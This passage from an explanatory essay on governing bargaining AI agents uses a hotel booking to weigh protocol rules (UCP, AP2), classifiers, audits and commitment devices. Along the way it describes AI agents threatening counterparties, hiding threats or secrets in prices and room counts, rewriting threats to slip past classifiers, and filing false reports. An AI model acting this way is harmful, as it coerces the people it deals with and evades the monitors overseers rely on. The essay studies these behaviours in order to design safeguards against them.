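| **If the hotel does not support the rule** | The purchase stops or goes to a person | The hotel ignores the rule | The rule drops out and the checkout continues |

The extension would need an operation that can cancel a finished booking and return the amount refunded and a receipt, because Agent2Agent's existing CancelTask operation cannot cancel a completed task or confirm a refund.

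The hotel could not sensibly mark the extension as required, because a buyer that never withdraws can book without it. The buyer wants to insist on the rule, but it can only check the hotel's agent card and go elsewhere if the extension is not listed.

UCP and AP2 together would protect the company better than either would alone, because UCP could let a purchase go through without the right of withdrawal. UCP would define where the hotel states its terms, and the AP2 constraint would make those terms a condition of payment. If the hotel dropped the UCP capability, its checkout would contain no withdrawal terms, the constraint would fail, and the agent could not pay on its own. If the hotel also declined to support AP2, UCP would by default require a person to confirm the purchase. In either case, a manager would have a chance to notice that the right was missing.

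### Why "no threats" escapes a format check

A ban on threats would need the same parts as the withdrawal rule. Choosing a type is easy, and the data could be a signed statement from the hotel that its agent has made no threats. But the algorithm could only confirm that the statement was present. A hotel that had threatened the company in a chat message at 16:30 could sign the statement at 16:50 and pass.

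The check could also cover the text of messages, but threats often look harmless. For example, the hotel's agent might write, "Your March bookings are safe as long as we settle this today." A list of forbidden words would miss this, but it might flag "Pay by 18:00 or we will cancel your reservation", which is usually an ordinary deadline.

In both messages, the hotel warns the company that something unwelcome will happen unless the company acts. The messages differ in whether the hotel has a right to do what it announces, and whether it would do so even with no hope of changing the company's mind. Releasing unpaid rooms makes sense for the hotel either way, but cancelling paid bookings costs it revenue, so that probably makes sense only as pressure. Software would need information about the hotel's contracts and costs to distinguish the two cases.

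A protocol could remove free text and allow only fixed fields. This would block the message about the March bookings but also stop agents from explaining unusual needs, which is a large part of what language models add to bargaining. Fixed fields also would not block every threat. Eberhardt and Habiba showed that an agent can hide a secret in a permitted number of rooms, and a hotel could hide a threat in a price. The hotel might phone the company to explain what a quote ending in 13 cents would mean, then send a valid quote for $6,000.13.

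The phone call alone would work just as well. The hotel could also use another protocol, or say nothing and cancel one of the company's ten other bookings as a demonstration. No check on the messages in one channel can cover these cases.

### What classifiers and audits could add

A classifier, a model trained to sort messages into categories, could look for threats by their meaning. AP2 requires deterministic code to check mandates, so a language model could not decide whether a mandate passes. But the company could run a classifier on incoming messages before its agent read them, without needing the hotel's agreement.

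Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this kind of arrangement an oversight layer, which consists of a monitor that detects when someone should intervene and an interface for doing so. They caution that people may ignore warnings that come too often. This is hard to avoid when the events being monitored are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a threat, and a classifier catches 90% of threats but also flags 2% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 threats and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alert in 23 would be real.

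These rates are invented, and a good classifier might do much better. If the real rates were similar, though, the classifier could pause a conversation and show it to the manager, but it should not cancel deals or fine hotels by itself. A hotel with access to the same classifier could also rewrite a threat until the classifier no longer flagged it.

An audit examines records after the event. If the agents sign and keep their messages, an auditor can read a conversation that one side complains about, with more time and context than a filter has. An auditor can also look for signs of threats that never appeared in a message. A hotel would look suspicious if it cancelled 2% of its group bookings overall but 15% of those where the customer had just refused a higher price, even if it had made all its threats by phone. This comparison misses successful threats, because they don't lead to cancellations.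 It also requires the hotel's records on many customers, which a booking platform might have but a single buyer would not.

Agents could report threats to a shared body, which might notice that several buyers had complained about one hotel. Chan and colleagues propose such reporting systems for harmful incidents, partly because an agent may see things that the other agent's developer cannot. They also expect false reports, since agents may learn to write convincing ones, and suggest that linking each report to a verified identity could help. Without that safeguard, the company's agent could demand a discount by threatening to falsely report the hotel for making threats.

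### The case for acting outside the model

Developers could instead train agents to keep their promises and make no threats. Chan and colleagues accept that such work is useful but argue that it needs "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact. They compare it to road safety, where trained drivers still need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

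The main advantage of infrastructure in bargaining is that a signature or a spending limit works the same way whichever model the other side uses. The company cannot retrain the hotel's agent and usually cannot inspect it, and in experiments, the same model has sometimes kept its word in one game and broken it in another. Infrastructure can also reward better models. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents against dealing with others that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection.

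Protocols can also supply shared defaults. Two agents might interpret a price offered "until 18:00" differently, and a common rule settles what it means before they negotiate. A small company also gets reasonable withdrawal terms without hiring a lawyer to write them. The experiment in which software-enforced contracts outperformed contracts in ordinary language supports this argument, though it used a board game. But whoever writes the defaults has power over everyone who accepts them. Chan and colleagues note that organisations could design protocols for their own financial benefit, for example by making it hard for agents to block advertising.

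Timing is another reason to act at this layer. Once many parties use a protocol, any party that abandons it on its own is worse off, so early mistakes are hard to correct. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. It lets any network claim a route without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took the site down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies such claims. Kang and Diponegoro argue that researchers have only a short time to propose governance rules before improvised ones become standard.

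For the same reason, adopting a poor norm early is risky. If every hotel programmed a 30-minute window and it turned out to suit only cheap rooms, changing it would take years. AP2 reduces this risk by putting a version number on each mandate format, so software can tell an old rule from a new one, but both sides still have to support the new rule.

Chan and colleagues catalogue possible infrastructure. They don't test whether it reduces conflict, and they take no position on what to build first. They point out that some tools help even when few others use them. A company can require its own agent to consult a manager before answering a threat, whatever the hotel does, but a right of withdrawal has no effect until a hotel accepts it.

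### Commitment tools also strengthen threats

Chan and colleagues recommend commitment devices, such as escrow and legal contracts, to help agents cooperate. But the same devices can make a threat credible. For example, an agent could set a reservation system to cancel a company's bookings at 20:00 unless the company pays.

Designers can address part of this by limiting what a commitment may do. The hotel case needs only a few automatic actions, such as holding a price, releasing a payment, and paying a refund or penalty within the same deal. A protocol could support these without letting an agent commit to harming the other party outside the deal. Courts similarly enforce sales contracts but not threats. Penalties also need a cap, because a $60,000 penalty for leaving a $6,000 deal would give the hotel power over the company for as long as the deal lasted.

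The right of withdrawal weakens some threats. If the company's agent gave in and accepted $180 a room, the manager could cancel within half an hour and lose at most $720 of the $7,200 total. But she would still need rooms, and the hotel could still carry out its threat.

A restricted protocol can avoid making threats like the hotel's easier, although the hotel could still make its threat through a general-purpose blockchain program. A standard method for proving any commitment would help blackmailers as well as honest sellers, so designers have a reason to standardise particular promises instead.

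### The parties that most need a rule can drop it

An optional norm could bind mainly the hotels that would have behaved well without it. A hotel that expects to break its promises will not volunteer for a rule that punishes doing so. In the experiments with enforced contracts, the weaker player gained most of the benefit, which suggests that a strong party may also decline to join.

Still, a buyer can learn from a refusal. If nearly every hotel in a city offers the right of withdrawal and one does not, the buyer can guess that this hotel has a reason and can ask for a lower price or use escrow. This only works if the buyer notices the refusal, which is easier when an AP2 constraint visibly fails than when a UCP capability is omitted.

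The guess is also unreliable while the rule is new. If only one hotel in 20 supports it, the other 19 may just not have updated their software, and a company that insisted on the rule would have few hotels to choose from. Someone would have to push adoption past this point. A large platform could make the rule a condition for selling through it, much as Google already rejects order updates in formats it does not support. Affinidi's gateway shows that rejecting requests without the required extension is technically simple.

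Governments could also make the norm a legal requirement. Sellers have reasons to resist rules that let buyers undo a purchase, and Chan and colleagues cite the US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges as an example of government intervention. A legal duty would bind sellers that no platform controls, but only within the government's jurisdiction.

### Buyers could abuse a right of withdrawal

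With the right to withdraw for 10% of the price, a company could book three hotels at 17:00, compare them for half an hour and cancel two. If each booking were $6,000, the two cancellations would cost $1,200, which might be worthwhile before an important event. The two cancelled hotels would have turned customers away in the meantime. A rival hotel could also make and cancel bookings to keep rooms off the market on a busy evening. AP2's rule against reusing a mandate would not prevent either practice, because a company could prepare a separate mandate for each booking in advance.

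Whether $600 is fair depends on how easily the hotel can resell the rooms. If it can resell all 40 at the same price with probability *s* and otherwise resells none, a withdrawal costs it (1 − *s*) × $6,000 on average. A $600 fee covers this only if *s* is at least 90%, which may be realistic a month before the stay but is much less likely at 17:30 on the evening of the stay. The illustrative rule would therefore probably be too generous to the company in the case it was written for. A better version would raise the fee as the stay approached or end the right to withdraw a day before.

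Easy withdrawal may also make buyers careless. Chan and colleagues raise this concern about "rollbacks", their term for tools that void or undo an agent's actions. If mistakes are easy to reverse, developers have less reason to build good oversight, users have less reason to watch their agents, and merchants find it harder to predict demand. They suggest charging users part of the cost, like an insurance co-payment, and the 10% fee does this. They also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable an agent is. A hotel could charge a higher fee to buyers that often withdraw, provided they cannot return under a new name.

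### Hotel bookings and conflicts between powerful systems

Critics could accept all of this for shopping and still doubt that it matters for the conflicts that worry the Center on Long-Term Risk. Software that checks refunds was not designed for a very capable AI system, or for a state that relies on one. A hotel has a building and a bank account and is subject to a court. Such a system or state might not be subject to any court and might not care about a $600 fee. It could also ignore a public protocol and communicate in a private one.

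In both settings, private information and unreliable promises can ruin a deal. Chan and colleagues give an example between the two. Future agents that run AI companies could each commit not to build systems above a certain capability level without sufficient safeguards, as long as the others did the same. Such a deal would need several of the norms in the list, including proof that each agent has the authority to bind its company, terms for leaving, and an arbiter that all sides accept.

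It would also have the same problem as escrow for hotel rooms, on a larger scale. As Chan and colleagues note, a blockchain program depends on a reliable source of information about the physical world. Finding out whether a company is secretly training a forbidden system would require inspectors or trustworthy monitoring of the company's computers, which no message format can supply.

Commerce may still be a useful place to test the norms, because little is lost if a test fails. Researchers could give one group of buying agents a right of withdrawal, leave another group without one, and count how often sellers made threats and how often buyers gave in. If agents threaten less when the other side can withdraw cheaply, that finding would be worth testing again where more is at stake. The right withdrawal fee would be much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how quickly a hotel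 can resell a room.
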